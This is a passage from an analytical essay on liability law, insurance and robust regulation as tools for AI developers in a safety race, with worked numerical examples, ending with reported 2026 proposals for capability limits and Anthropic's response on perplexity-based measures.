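Chakravarty and Kelsey (2017), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, extend the analysis to accidents in which the victim can also take care. In their example, care of x costs the injurer x², and an accident causes damage of 1 - x - y, where y is the victim's care. If π is the probability of an accident, the efficient care is π/2. Under strict liability, the injurer chooses

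x = [d × w + (1 - d) × π] / 2,

where d is again distrust and w is pessimism. The injurer takes too much care if w is above π and too little if it is below. When accidents are rare, even someone who is mostly optimistic can therefore be too careful.

With π at 25% and d at 0.5, the efficient care is 0.125. Under strict liability, a pure pessimist chooses 0.31 and a pure optimist 0.06. Under negligence, both choose 0.125. The optimist complies because compliance costs 0.016, while falling short has an expected cost of 0.121 even by the optimist's own estimate. An optimist would ignore the standard only if d were above about 0.94.

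Negligence could have a further advantage when nobody knows how well safety work prevents disasters. A developer that doubts its safety work has little reason to do it under strict liability, because it expects to pay anyway. Under negligence, doing the required work protects it from liability even if a disaster happens. But the court must decide how much safety work to require, and it may know no more than the developer about how well that work prevents disasters. Chakravarty and Kelsey assume that the court can estimate the probability of an accident from similar past cases, but there are no such cases for AI disasters.

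They also assume that care reduces the size of the damage but not its probability. They find this more reasonable under ambiguity, since people who do not know a probability are unlikely to know how care affects it. Such care is self-insurance in the terms used earlier, whereas the safety effort in race models is self-protection. They expect most of their results to have counterparts when care affects the probability.

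The case for negligence also depends on how one models ambiguity. Chakravarty and Kelsey note that it may not be robust under smooth preferences. In *Ambiguous Beliefs on Damages and Civil Liability Theories*, Mondello (2013) studies injurers who are unsure how much harm a major accident would cause. In that model, both rules lead to the same level of care, and neither reaches the best level.

Chakravarty and Kelsey propose adding punitive damages to negligence for cases where courts cannot observe everything that matters, such as the quality of the cement in an oil well. The injurer would pay for the damage plus a fine if the damage was so large that both sides must have been careless. Ambiguity-averse injurers give extra weight to the fine, while ambiguity-averse victims do not count on receiving it, so both have a reason to be careful. But to set the right fine, the court has to know how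 much the injurer dislikes ambiguity, and a very large fine could force a company to close.

If developers and the public disagree about the danger, the choice of liability rule also determines whose beliefs set the level of care. *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (Franzoni, 2021) shows that the injurer's beliefs set it under strict liability and the victim's under negligence. Negligence is the better rule when the injurer is more worried than the victim. Strict liability with damages above the actual harm is better when the victim is more worried, which would be the case for AI if the public thinks disaster more likely than developers do.

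### Damages in a race

None of these liability models includes a competitor. To add strict liability to the two-developer race, suppose a developer whose system causes a disaster must pay D, measured in units of a safe win. With a loser's share of zero, winning is then worth

q(s) - D × p(s) = 1 - (1 + D) × p(s).

The developer therefore acts as if severity were (1 + D) times as high. When k = 1, the chance of disaster it accepts falls from 1/3 to 1/[3(1 + D)]. If the damages equal the value of winning (D = 1), the chance falls from 33% to 17%.

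Liability also changes how developers respond to doubts about safety work. In the next table, severity is 0.5 and effectiveness is either 0.5 or 1.

| Damages (D) | Expected-utility effort | Maxmin effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.519 | 0.444 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1.5 | 0.756 | 0.800 |

At D = 1, winning with no safety effort has an expected value of zero, so developers' doubts about safety work no longer affect how careful they are. When D is above 1, the developers who most doubt safety work are the most careful, because they need to do more of it before winning is worthwhile.

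These results assume that the developer pays after every disaster. But it can pay only from what it still owns, and most of the prize is future profits that the disaster would destroy. If the developer can pay after only half of the possible disasters, damages of 1 have the same effect as damages of 0.5. If it can never pay, the result is the same as in the first row. Liability therefore works best for accidents that the company survives, and gives it no extra reason to avoid those that end the race for everybody.

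Lawyers call a company that cannot pay for the harm it might cause "judgment-proof". In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) recommends requiring the few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably with one specialised insurer that they might own jointly. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.

Insurance could help because developers pay the premium before any disaster. If the insurer charges careless developers more, they have a reason to be careful even about disasters that would bankrupt them. The insurer can also refuse to cover developers that do not follow its safety rules. But to set premiums that reward safety work correctly, the insurer needs to estimate how much that work reduces the risk. Insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful because it covers part of the loss.

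### Rules for a regulator that knows less than developers

A regulator could instead limit development directly. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator that does not know what a developer will learn about its technology, how fast it will learn, or whether it can learn anything. The regulator and the developer start with the same estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful, but the developer wants to develop it further than the regulator does. The regulator looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer may learn.

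The robust rule combines a fixed fee for starting with a hard limit on how far the developer may go. Suppose the technology is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. If it is beneficial, developing it to level l is worth l to the developer and l to society. If it is harmful, it costs the developer 0.1l² and society 0.4l². Without the rule, a developer that doesn't learn which is true would stop at level 5, where society's expected loss is 2.5. The rule sets the limit at 2, which maximizes the combined expected gain of the developer and society, and charges a fee of 0.8, the developer's entire expected gain at that level. Society then expects 0.2 from the technology and 0.8 from the fee.

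No rule can guarantee a better result, because the developer might learn nothing and would stay out if it expected a loss. Learning can only improve the result, because if bad news makes the developer stop before the limit, the more cautious regulator would have wanted to stop too. The fee stays the same up to the limit because a tax that rose with each step could make the developer stop when the regulator would prefer it to continue.

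The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. A developer that has seen no disaster becomes slightly more confident and continues, although the regulator would stop if it held the same belief. Without a hard limit, weak optimism can lead to arbitrarily bad results for the regulator. The limit also stops a developer that has good reason to be confident, because the regulator cannot tell the two kinds of developer apart.

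This rule still requires the regulator to know how likely the technology is to be harmful and how much harm each level would do. Fixed fees and hard limits remain optimal even if the regulator is also unsure of the developer's payoffs. If the regulator learns over time, it should move the limit, but only in response to changes in its own beliefs. The model has a single developer, so it leaves out pressure from rivals.

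A limit that binds every developer removes some of that pressure. In the two-developer race, capping each developer's speed at 0.4 forces both to put at least 0.6 into safety, and each still wins half the time. With a severity of 0.5, maxmin developers who doubt that safety work is effective would otherwise put nothing into safety, so the cap lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to 35% if effectiveness is 0.5 and to 20% if it is 1. Both developers gain as long as safety work has any effect, so they can agree that a cap would help without agreeing on the risk function. They would still need to know the risk function to choose the best cap.

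### Proposed limits on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits of this general kind in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would need safeguards in place before each step up.

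Pachocki had suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Labs would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

A lab can check whether it has met such a condition without estimating the chance of disaster. In the race models, pessimism about safety research often leads developers to speed up, whereas under this condition they would have to wait at the limit. But someone has to decide which milestone is enough for each limit, and that requires a judgement about an unknown safety threshold. Labs will also be more tempted to break the commitment if the milestones prove very hard to reach.

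Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity: it misses much of what makes models capable, labs could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches the model to solve problems and write code, so labs that had reached the limit could keep racing in the second stage.
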